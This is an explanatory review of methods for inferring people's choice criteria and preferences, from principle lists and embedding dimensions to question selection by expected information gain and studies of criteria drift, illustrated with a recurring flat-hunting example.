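The ranking score in the fifth step, right minus wrong, combines coverage and accuracy. Per comparison, it equals coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1). Findeis and colleagues tested several suspicious-looking principles on 5,115 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and their results illustrate the trade-off.

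| Choose the answer that… | Coverage | Accuracy | Right minus wrong, per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 13.8 |
| uses a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 11.2 |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2% | 40.8% | −1.9 |

The principle about length ranks first because it applies to nearly every pair, even though it is wrong more than 40% of the time. The principle about neutrality is wrong more often than right, which suggests that these users tended to choose against neutral answers.

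When a principle applies to only a few comparisons, its high accuracy is often a coincidence. Clifford and colleagues chose principles by a different rule, adding whichever one most improved the whole list's predictions on the training comparisons. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle they selected applied to only about two of the 520 training comparisons (0.4%) and was right every time. The principles from that run had an average accuracy of 88% on the training comparisons but only 59% on held-out ones.

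The two measures also don't show how much a principle adds to the rest of the list. "Gives more detail" and "is more elaborate" could both score very well, but the second would add almost nothing to a list that already included the first.

### Turning a list of principles into a decision

Suppose the flat-hunter's choices yield three principles: choose the flat with more daylight, the one with the shorter commute, and the one nearer a supermarket. The first favours Q and the second favours P. If P is also nearer a supermarket, a majority vote picks P. A rule that follows whichever applicable principle has been most accurate in the past picks Q if that principle is daylight. A language model given the list and both descriptions could pick either, and nobody can inspect how it settled the conflict.

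Unlike the weights in a logit model, a list of criteria written as sentences does not settle conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues argue that such a list is therefore not yet a decision rule. They divide the work into three steps: proposing principles, working out which option each principle favours, and combining those judgements into a choice. To measure how much the last step matters, they kept the principles fixed and combined them in five ways. They did this with six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and averaged the results over the eighteen pairs of model and dataset.

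They also tried to improve the principles with a refinement called ICAI+, which tests each new principle on up to 100 training comparisons and drops it early if it rarely applies or if its accuracy falls below about 55%. If its accuracy is between about 55% and 65%, a language model rewrites the principle to fix its mistakes, using examples where it was right and examples where it was wrong. The refined principles are broader and have more exceptions. One favours an answer that "provides concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity", whereas the unrefined lists include narrow principles, such as one that favours "more specific hashtags".

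| Way of combining the principles | Held-out accuracy, original principles | Held-out accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees together | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language-model judge and the majority vote picked the same option in 73% of held-out comparisons. Two methods with those accuracies would have agreed about 53% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the list of principles constrains the outcome. But in the other 27% of comparisons, the choice depended on how the principles were combined. After refinement, the two methods agreed in 78% of comparisons.

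With the refined principles, the judge's lead over the majority vote shrank from almost four points to one. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge had been making up for vague or narrow principles with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy is not evidence about the people whose choices the list is meant to explain. A majority vote has no such preferences, is nearly as accurate with the refined principles, and lets a reader trace every prediction to particular principles.

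A decision tree can express any rule for combining verdicts, but it must be very large to reproduce a majority vote over many principles. For an odd number d of principles that always apply, an exact tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. A branch can't end in a choice until it has found (d+1)/2 verdicts for that option, because the remaining verdicts might all favor the other one, so each end point covers only a small share of the possible patterns of verdicts. With 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 end points, far too many to read or to fit to a few hundred choices. A small tree relies on a handful of principles, and its low accuracy suggests that people's choices reflect many weak considerations at once.

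Language models also interpret the same principles differently. When two models both judged that one of the original principles applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time. The same model agreed with itself across repeated runs 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%. The flat-hunter would face a similar problem if she approved the sentence "choose a flat with character" and the system then took it to mean exposed beams. A fitted weight on daylight is less open to interpretation because it refers to a measurement that everyone can look up.

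### Finding reasons before anyone chooses

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also use a language model to propose reasons, but they ask it for reasons on both sides of each comparison without revealing what anyone chose. They aim to narrow the range of explanations that a choice model allows. For example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State is probably not choosing by alphabetical order, but an ordinary logit model does not rule out that explanation.

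The problem is severe when options are texts. The embedding model in this study turned each option into 4,096 numbers. A logit model could give each number its own weight, but 20 choices from one person are far too few to estimate 4,096 weights. The researchers therefore reduce the numbers to ten or fifteen named dimensions.

The method first samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, a language model generates five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other. The model merges these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and then into the final dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humour. For moral dilemmas, they include moral integrity, social harmony and privacy.

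A dimension's name is not enough to place a film on it, so the language model next compares films in pairs, deciding, for example, which of two has more emotional depth. It judges each pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers discard inconsistent verdicts. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining verdicts, which gives every film a score on that dimension. They then use regression to find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores. This direction is a list of 4,096 multipliers. Multiplying each number in a film's embedding by the corresponding multiplier and adding the results gives an estimate of the film's emotional depth, even if the language model has never judged that film.

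If φ(A) and φ(B) are the embeddings of two films and v_k is the direction for dimension k, the difference between the films on that dimension is

u_k = v_k · (φ(A) − φ(B))

The logit rule then uses a weighted sum of these ten differences. The dimensions are the same for everyone, so there are only ten weights to estimate for each person.

The researchers tested this in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, in which each participant made 20 choices. Some participants also corrected the model's inferences, but for 153 people in the first experiment and 152 in the second, the model learned from choices alone. It predicted each choice from the person's other 19. The comparison model was the same except that it used ten random directions in the embedding instead of the named dimensions. The named dimensions raised held-out accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for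 dilemmas and 6.8 for films. With the settings the researchers had fixed before the experiments, the gains were 7.3 and 4.6 points.

Ten random directions are a weak baseline, though, because they omit most of what distinguishes one film from another. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which options vary most without using words, is a stronger baseline. The named dimensions predicted better than this technique for dilemmas and about equally well for films. The film result shows that a system can use readable dimensions without losing accuracy, which is useful if a person is going to check them, but it does not show that naming the dimensions makes predictions more accurate.

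For dilemmas and films, the ten dimensions also captured only about 15% of the variation among the options' embeddings. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to anyone's choices, but a person who watches films for the costumes will not find that criterion among the ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues caution that the dimensions may carry the biases of the language model that named them.

### Finding the differences first and naming them later

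A system can also look for patterns in how options differ and use a language model only to describe them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first take each pair of chatbot answers and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. The limit on active features encourages the network to learn features that each correspond to one recognisable difference.

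A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the two answers, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its judgments do not reliably correlate with the feature, the researchers discard the description. They use people's choices only after this step, when they fit a logit model to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding answer length constant.

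Because the method identifies features before it considers the choices, it also shows what a set of comparisons could reveal about anyone. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur within the pairs measurable preferences, and those that predict the choices expressed preferences. Participants in PRISM and in another collection, Community Alignment, were told to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differ more in content, such as how much they discuss the environment. People's choices in PRISM can reveal little about how much they care about differences that its pairs rarely contain.

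On average across seven collections, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a language model trained directly on the choices did. Some of the gap may come from criteria that the embedding does not represent. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because a text embedding is unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

They also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the strongest preference in the Chatbot Arena data. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. This is a good reason to look at the differences first, since a language model asked to explain a choice may not suggest that the person wanted toxic content.

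People in the same dataset can also weigh a feature differently. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. A set of principles derived from everyone's choices would include a preference for bulleted lists, which would be wrong for those people.

### Keeping several hypotheses about one person

An assistant that serves one person has far fewer choices to learn from than a company studying thousands of users, and several explanations will usually fit those choices. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five weighted explanations at once. Each is a short statement of what the person seems to want from a chatbot, such as concise details or more cautious wording.

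After every choice, a language model scores the available answers as if a given explanation were true. The logit rule turns those scores into choice probabilities, which the system uses to update the weight on each explanation, as in Bayes' rule.

For the flats, the system might start with three equally weighted explanations: she works at home and needs light, she hates travelling, and she wants to save money. Suppose the language model scores Q two points above P under the first explanation, two points below P under the second, and equal to P under the third. The probabilities of her choosing Q are then 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, and after she picks Q the weights become 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33. The explanation about money keeps its weight of a third because P and Q cost the same. A system that kept only the best explanation would have dropped it, although her choice was no evidence against it.

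HyperTrace also rewrites or replaces its explanations as choices come in, whereas the hypotheses in the examples about the flat-hunter's weights stayed fixed. When one or two explanations hold most of the weight, it copies the strong ones and drops weak ones, then merges near-duplicates and fills the empty places with explanations about something different. At the end of a conversation, it stores the five explanations in a longer-term memory, labelled by topic, because someone may want blunt answers about programming and gentle ones about a family quarrel. The longer the conversation and the clearer the favourite among the five, the more the new results change that memory.

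The system rewrites an explanation in light of a choice and then uses the same choice to weigh it, so the weights may overstate how well supported the explanation is. They are better read as a ranking than as probabilities. Predicting later choices is a fairer test, and the researchers ran it on 50 PRISM users. After 20 turns of conversation, a language model with HyperTrace's profile of the user predicted 61% of choices correctly. The best rival method, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences in up to ten bullet points, reached 54%. On a second dataset with simulated users, HyperTrace reached 38% and the rival 30%.

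Much of HyperTrace's gain on PRISM seems to come from skipping turns that carry little information about lasting preferences, such as greetings or cases where one answer is worse by anyone's standards. It skipped 49% of the turns. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 61% to 51%, below that of the running summary. Removing the long-term memory and keeping only the five current explanations lowered accuracy to 55%.

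### Whether a predictive criterion is the one the person used

With any of these methods, a criterion's success in predicting a person's choices does not by itself show that the person used it. Findeis and colleagues say so, and their software displays a warning every time it produces a list of principles. Some of the lists from AlpacaEval include a principle to prefer verbose or redundant answers. Few people probably wanted redundancy. More likely, they wanted something that long answers tend to contain, such as more information, or they were swayed by length without noticing.

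Movva and colleagues found a more misleading case in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was not relevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The criterion "you dislike answers about sustainability" would predict these users' choices well as long as the questions stayed the same, but it would fail if one of them asked how to insulate a house. The feeding robot that carried its spoon past the mouth had the same kind of fault.

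Quite different lists can also predict choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two language models derive principles from the same PRISM choices. One model's list included showing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while the other's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, respectively. These figures would not help a PRISM participant decide which list described her.

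Some evidence suggests that the proposed criteria are related to people's own reasons. Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and the system of Movva and colleagues had no access to these notes. A language model checked 5,000 of them and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. The difference is large, but the check is lenient, since random features pass it a third of the time, and about 40% of the notes matched none of the active features. The notes are also an imperfect standard, because people may misreport why they chose.

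The artificial data about cats and ice cream avoids that difficulty because the researchers wrote the rules. But those rules were easy to tell apart. A harder test would use rules that nearly always lead to the same choice, such as preferring bright flats and preferring quiet ones in a city where the bright flats are also the quiet ones. A language model would have little evidence to separate the two rules, and would probably name whichever sounded more usual.

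Such guesses will often be right, because people often choose for the usual reasons, but they will be wrong for anyone with an unusual reason. If the flat-hunter turned down P because her former partner lives on that street, neither listing contains her reason. The system will still attribute her choice to daylight, and it may go on predicting her choices correctly until it recommends a bright flat on the same street.

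## Choosing which options to show next

The examples a system shows determine what it can learn, and it can show each person only a few. Researchers therefore treat each question as a small experiment and, before asking it, estimate how much the answer is likely to reveal.

### Expected information gain

The usual estimate is expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for comparing scientific experiments. For a question about preferences,

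expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the person's true criteria were known

Uncertainty here means entropy. If an observer assigns probability p to one of two possible answers, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The second term in the definition is the uncertainty that would remain even if the observer knew her criteria, for example because she slips or the options are close.

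Before the flat-hunter has chosen anything, the two hypotheses about her are equally likely, and the scale is 5. She picks Q over P with probability 0.23 under the commute hypothesis and 0.77 under the daylight hypothesis. The average is 0.5, so the observer's uncertainty about her answer is one bit. If the observer knew which hypothesis was true, the uncertainty would be 0.78 bits in either case. The observer can therefore expect her answer to give about 0.22 bits of information about which hypothesis is true.

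We get the same figure by measuring uncertainty about the hypotheses instead of the answer. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Whichever flat she picks, the probability of one hypothesis rises to 0.77, which leaves 0.78 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.22 bits.

Other pairs do better or worse:

| Pair | Chance of the first flat if commute matters most | Chance of the first flat if daylight matters most | Expected gain in bits |
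|---|---|---|---|
| Q and P | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Two flats alike except for rent scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two flats whose commute and daylight scores differ by 0.02 in opposite directions | 0.49 | 0.51 | under 0.001 |
| A sunlit flat with the worst commute and a windowless one with the best | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The observer cannot be sure how she will answer the rent question, but neither answer would favour one hypothesis over the other, because both give rent the same weight.

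### Building a pair that separates light from quiet

Suppose the observer wants to know whether she puts a weight of 0.6 on daylight and nothing on quiet, or the reverse. In the city where bright flats are always quiet, both hypotheses predict the same answer for every pair of real flats, so the expected gain from asking about any of them is zero.

A system can build a better pair from a bright, noisy flat and a dark, quiet one. The probability that she chooses the bright flat is 0.86 if she cares about daylight and 0.14 under the other hypothesis, so her answer provides 0.41 bits of information on average. If she chooses the brighter flat in two such pairs, the probability that she cares about daylight rises to 0.97.

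She may want both qualities equally, in which case she takes either flat with probability 0.5. If the observer starts with all three hypotheses equally likely, the probability of this one is still exactly 1/3 after one answer. It would rise to 0.68 if she split her choices evenly over four such pairs.

### Questions a person can answer

A question reveals little about a person's preferences if they can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A popular earlier method, volume removal, selects the questions whose answers the robot can least predict. Using this method, the robot would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody could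 give one reliably.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that offers the same option twice. Offering the flat-hunter P or P would score as well as P or Q, because the observer gives each option a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. It is high when the observer can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy to choose.

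In their simulations, robots that chose questions by information gain learned faster. People who tried both methods also found the information-gain questions easier. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), tested both methods with simulated users and with human participants, who each answered 15 questions from each method. Information gain again led to faster learning and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

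However, the formula treats a question as easy if the choice model predicts a confident answer, even if the person has to read two pages of details first. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. They prove that a system choosing questions this way should stop when even the best remaining question has a penalty larger than its expected gain.

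Suppose the system asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information, a threshold that accounts for the flat-hunter's time. It expects 0.22 bits from comparing P with Q, so it asks. After she picks Q, it expects 0.16 bits from a new pair with the same gap in scores, so it asks again. If she chooses the brighter flat again, the expected gain from a third such pair is only 0.07 bits, and the system stops with the daylight hypothesis at a probability of 0.92. If she chooses the flat with the shorter commute instead, the hypotheses are equally probable again and the system continues. The theory doesn't specify how many bits a minute of her time is worth, so the designer has to decide.

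### Questions in ordinary language

A system that asks open-ended questions has no fixed list of options or weights to calculate with. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model propose a varied set of hypotheses about the person and a set of possible questions. The model estimates how someone would answer each question if each hypothesis were true, and the system uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain. It asks the question with the highest gain, discards hypotheses that conflict with the answer, and repeats the process.

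They illustrate the calculation with the game 20 Questions, after the player has learned that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the man were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
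| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal shows why the second term matters. Its answer is hard to predict, and would be even if the player knew who the man was.

In the actual games, another language model answered the questions. GPT-4o identified the celebrity 45% of the time when it simply made up its own questions and 86% with the full method. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer, without subtracting the second term, gave 64%. When GPT-4o was given the same hypotheses and candidate questions and asked to pick the most informative question, it succeeded only 50% of the time, so much of the improvement came from the explicit calculation. Discarding inconsistent hypotheses also mattered, since in one game a smaller model that had just learned the target was male still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis.

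Preferences are harder to infer than names. Choudhury and colleagues took 200 people's film ratings, had a language model turn each set into a paragraph describing that person's taste, and had another model answer five multiple-choice questions as that person. The full method led to better-rated recommendations than either simpler method, and choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than letting the model improvise. But the model that answered the questions also rated the recommended films, and it based all its answers on one tidy paragraph, while a real person's tastes may be less settled.

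### Aiming at the decision instead of the weights

Someone looking for a flat may not need an accurate estimate of every weight. If the rent scores of P and Q both fell from 0.5 to 0, the pair would separate the two hypotheses equally well, because rent cancels out, but she might never take either flat. *LILO* (2025) favours pairs containing a likely winner by scoring each pair on the expected value of its better option. For P and Q, that is 0.66, the average of P's 0.68 under the commute hypothesis and Q's 0.64 under the daylight hypothesis. With the lower rent scores, it falls to 0.56.

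*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty about how the person would rank the available options. This lets the system compare several types of question on one scale, such as asking someone to choose between two investment portfolios, say which of two criteria matters more, or confirm a rule. At each turn, it estimates how much each possible question would reduce that uncertainty and generally asks the one with the largest expected reduction. A separate early phase looks for criteria missing from the list.

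To find some of its questions about rules, the system looks for an option that its estimated weights rank highly but that breaks a rule the person has stated. If the flat-hunter had said she would never rent from a relative, and her cousin's flat ranked near the top, the system could ask whether she really meant never. Weights alone can't record that answer properly, so the system stores rules separately, as either strict limits or tendencies.

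Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE by having a language model play five invented investors, with hidden preference weights, choosing from 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the gap in value between the best portfolio for an investor and the one GUIDE recommended.

| System | Regret after 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE with pairwise choices as the only way to refine weights | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
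| The same, without the search for missing criteria | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| OPEN, an earlier system | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |

Using a variety of question types helped only slightly at first and did harm later. Tiwari and colleagues think that late in a session, a question of a less recently used type could look informative but disturb estimates that were already good. Comparing question types on a common scale is fair only if the system models the answers to every type equally well. They had already added corrections for differences in how well it does so, including a penalty for types that had recently produced smaller gains than predicted. Searching for missing criteria made a much larger difference. These results all come from simulations in which the investors' hidden preferences were weighted sums, the form that GUIDE assumes.

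### Where the first weights come from

Expected information gain depends on what the observer already believes. Suppose the observer had given the commute hypothesis a probability of 0.9 because of the flat-hunter's remark about commuting. Showing her P and Q would then yield an expected gain of only 0.08 bits. If the system asked only questions with an expected gain above 0.1 bits, it would not show her the pair and would never observe that she picks Q.

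In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) get starting beliefs from a language model. They ask it for quantities with a familiar meaning, such as how many Swiss francs a particular commuter would pay to save an hour, and convert the replies into weights for a logit model. The method does not choose questions, but a system that does could start from its weights. Unlike GUIDE and BED-LLM, it was tested on real people's choices in seven existing datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Most of the choices came from surveys, but one dataset recorded actual trips in London.

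Before any of a person's choices were observed, the language model's weights predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a start with no information. The largest gain, from 22% to 62% on the London trips, somewhat overstates the advantage, because even guessing at random among the four modes of travel would have scored 25%. The advantage shrank quickly. A single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy on the London trips, the beer survey and a survey about electric cars, while a lead of 2 to 4 points lasted on three other datasets.

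Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the weights with models fitted to surveys of other people. The language model's predicted probabilities were as good as those of a model fitted to roughly 6 to 40 people. On most datasets, they were almost as good when the language model had no information about the individual, so most of its predictive value came from general knowledge, such as how much travellers dislike delays.

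A language model's confidence is less useful than its best guess. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model for a plausible range around each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned from choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad range. A method that chose questions using the original, narrower ranges would treat nearly every question as settled.

### Cases that tell candidate rules apart

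When the criteria are strict rules, a system can find informative cases by logic alone. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICK, a tool for programmers who describe a rule in English and want a language model to write it in code. The model writes several versions, and PICK finds cases that some versions accept and others reject for the programmer to judge. If the flat-hunter wanted alerts for flats "within 30 minutes of work", one version might count only the train ride and another the whole journey. The first would accept a flat with a 25-minute train ride and a 12-minute walk, and the second would reject it.

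Each judgement counts for or against every version, and PICK drops a version after two votes against it. In early trials it dropped a version after one vote, and many participants eliminated every version, often including the right one. In a sample run with four versions of a rule for computer file paths, four judgements left one version.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with people. For rules about text patterns, one group of 50 participants chose directly from a list of coded versions. Two other groups of 50 judged cases, one with the list in view and one without.

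| Rule | Correct when choosing from the list | Correct when judging cases, list shown | Correct when judging cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of the letters a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

None of the listed versions of the date rule was correct, and judging cases made people much more likely to reject them all. Being able to reject every option is also useful when inferring criteria, because a system that only compares its hypotheses with one another will always rank one first, even when all of them are wrong. However, the participants had a written description of the rule, so the study shows only that well-chosen cases help people recognise a rule they have been given, which is easier than working out their own criteria.

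PICK is designed to show good cases rather than search for the most informative ones. People misjudge cases and change their minds, so choosing cases with mathematical precision may help little, and a long wait for the best case would interrupt the process. The case that best separates two versions of a rule may also be confusing. For example, the date 10-10-2012 could separate them well, but readers can't tell from it whether the day or the month comes first, as they easily could from 22-04-2012.

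### When a well-chosen question fails

Survey designers have long used estimated weights to decide which options to compare, so that each choice gives more information. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* (Iles and Rose, 2014) compared this approach with a standard design, in which attributes vary independently. The 623 participants, from rural north India, chose between healthcare providers for treating a fever, and almost half described themselves as illiterate. The more informative design led people, especially those who could not read, to ignore more of the attributes. It gave better estimates once the researchers allowed for this, but the benefit depended on the accuracy of the starting weights, which came from a pilot survey of 16 people.

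Informative options can also be unrealistic. In the flat example, the pair with the highest expected gain was a windowless flat beside the office and a sunlit one at the far end of the line. She might reject any windowless flat outright, a rule she never needs with ordinary listings, and the observer would mistake her refusal for a large weight on daylight. Descriptions can also be too abstract. *A labelled discrete choice experiment adds realism to the choices presented*, a study of tests for a condition of the gullet, named each test because patients could not realistically imagine the discomfort of an anonymous "test A".

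The evidence on whether making many choices tires people is mixed. *The role of environmental impact in healthcare providers' choices of inhalers* split 18 choices into two sets of nine to limit the burden on each participant. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, which asked Swedish beef buyers to make 22 choices each, cites a review of five earlier studies that found no sign of fatigue. It also cites evidence that people draw finer distinctions as they make more choices. If so, later answers may be more precise, but they may also reflect criteria that the person did not have at the start.

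A wrong list of hypotheses is harder to detect than a tired participant. Suppose the flat-hunter cares about neither light nor quiet, but feels safer on a high floor, and high floors in her city happen to be both bright and quiet. The system shows her a bright, noisy flat and a dark, quiet one, both on the third floor. She picks at random, yet her answer raises the probability of one of the two wrong hypotheses to 0.86. The 0.41 bits the system expected to gain were only information about which of those two hypotheses was true.

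More pairs of the same kind would eventually produce an even split if she wanted neither light nor quiet, but also if she wanted both equally. To distinguish these cases, the system would need to show her a bright, quiet flat and a dark, noisy one on the same floor. That comparison provided no information when the only question was whether she wanted light or quiet, but it would provide about 0.11 bits on average once the system allows for her wanting neither.

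## How people refine the criteria they are offered

If a system's list of criteria includes only light and quiet, the flat-hunter could answer its questions all afternoon without revealing that she feels safer on a high floor. She could add that in one sentence if the system let her see and edit the list. Several recent tools allow this, and researchers have begun to test whether the edited lists describe people better than the originals.

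### The InDecision loop

In InDecision, the tool that 11 people tried on their own upcoming decisions, the flat-hunter would start by writing a few lines in her own words about her move and what she thinks she wants. A language model then writes eight options intended to make her reconsider. If she asked for a short commute, they might include a dark flat beside her office and a sunny one forty minutes away. She can add or remove options, but she must cut the list to the three that appeal to her most before she can continue.

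The model uses the flat-hunter's description and her three picks to infer up to six criteria that might explain the picks better than her description does. She sorts them into tiers of importance, deletes any that seem wrong and adds any that are missing. For each criterion she keeps, the tool offers several narrower meanings. In graduate admissions, for example, "research acumen" could mean published work or skill in experimental design. The flat-hunter might have to decide whether "daylight" means large windows or sun at breakfast, since a west-facing flat with large windows would not get morning sun.

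InDecision then generates eight new options that either fit the criteria she kept or challenge them, and she repeats the process. A challenging option might bring two of her criteria into conflict in a way she hasn't yet considered. She stops when she feels confident in her list despite the challenges. Castañeda and colleagues describe the person as the judge and the AI as a "provocateur". InDecision picks options to make the person notice something she has left out, whereas a system that maximises expected information gain picks them to reduce its own uncertainty.

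The pilots exposed a flaw in the fixed order of the steps. People thought of new criteria while looking at options, and of new options while ranking criteria, but they forgot most of these ideas before the next step. A ranked list also cannot show dependencies between criteria, which some people wanted to include. The flat-hunter, for example, might care about a lift only if the flat is above the third floor.

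Some people who came with a choice between two things were surprised to see options that combined the advantages of both. Others weren't sure whom the exercise was for. Those who thought the system needed the information tried to explain their circumstances in as much detail as possible, while others saw the steps as a way to help themselves think.

A small pilot can expose such problems, because a few people are enough to show that a design loses their ideas. It can't show how common they are, especially as the researchers were still trying out different designs. The researchers also don't report comparing the criteria with lists that people wrote unaided, or checking whether anyone's final criteria matched their eventual decision.

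Larger studies of older tools support the basic idea. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) reviews example critiquing, a technique dating back to 1982. The system shows a product and the person says what they want changed, as in "an apartment similar to this, but with a better ambience". People often don't know they have a preference until an option violates it. A traveller may not think to mention where she changes planes until an itinerary sends her through an airport she dislikes.

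The systems can also suggest options designed to bring out such preferences. They look for an option that would probably become the best if the person had one more preference than those stated so far. For someone who has mentioned only rent and commute, that might be a slightly more expensive flat with a balcony. Researchers tested these suggestions with 63 users of a public website and with 40 volunteers, half of whom used a version without them. In both studies, people who saw the suggestions stated more preferences and made more accurate decisions.

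### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term "criteria drift" after watching nine software developers use a tool called EvalGen. A language model read tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things, and wrote a sentence about each. The developers had to decide what counted as a good answer. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers could edit. They then graded answers as good or bad, and EvalGen used the grades to choose an automatic check for each criterion.

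Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They usually deleted some and added one or two. But once they began grading, many became unsure what their criteria were. They had to grade answers to find out which criteria to grade them by.

The developers' criteria changed in two ways. Some developers added a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad answer. Some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require it only of most items. Another noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags was for. This developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

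Two people could also approve the same written criterion and mean different things by it. One developer wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, including Nike. Another wanted it to report Nike but leave out the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both developers the same code, which checked for the symbol. The code's results matched only the second developer's grades.

Drift is a problem for the choice models described earlier, which assume that a person applies the same weights to every choice. If the flat-hunter begins to care about balconies at the tenth viewing, her first nine choices are evidence about an earlier set of criteria, and a model fitted to all her choices will describe neither set well. Several of the developers changed their earlier grades, but one twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

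The developers who graded some answers before choosing criteria found it very useful, and others wished they had done so. One suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading would have produced final criteria, because the criteria changed to fit the particular answers the model produced. They compare the developers to courts, whose standards keep developing with new cases.

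### Discovery, or an effect of the examples

The traveller who objects to an airport has probably discovered a dislike she already had. The two developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may instead have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. Pu and Chen describe a similar pattern in a set of studies of shoppers, where every user changed at least one initial preference during the search, often because no product met all their preferences. A shopper who gives up on finding a light camera with a powerful zoom may still want both features as much as before.

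Examples might also create a criterion. If three of the eight flats that InDecision generates have balconies, the flat-hunter may add "balcony" to her list because balconies are on her mind. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found reason to worry about this. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for judging a chatbot's answers. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, such as a question about losing weight, then revised or added to them after reading three answers.

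Some additions responded to mistakes. One dietitian added a rule against carb cycling, which she considered potentially harmful, after an answer recommended it. Other additions followed what the answers happened to contain. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian, for example, asked for a bulleted list of foods. Criteria from experts, ordinary users and five language models also became more alike once all of them were given the same answers.

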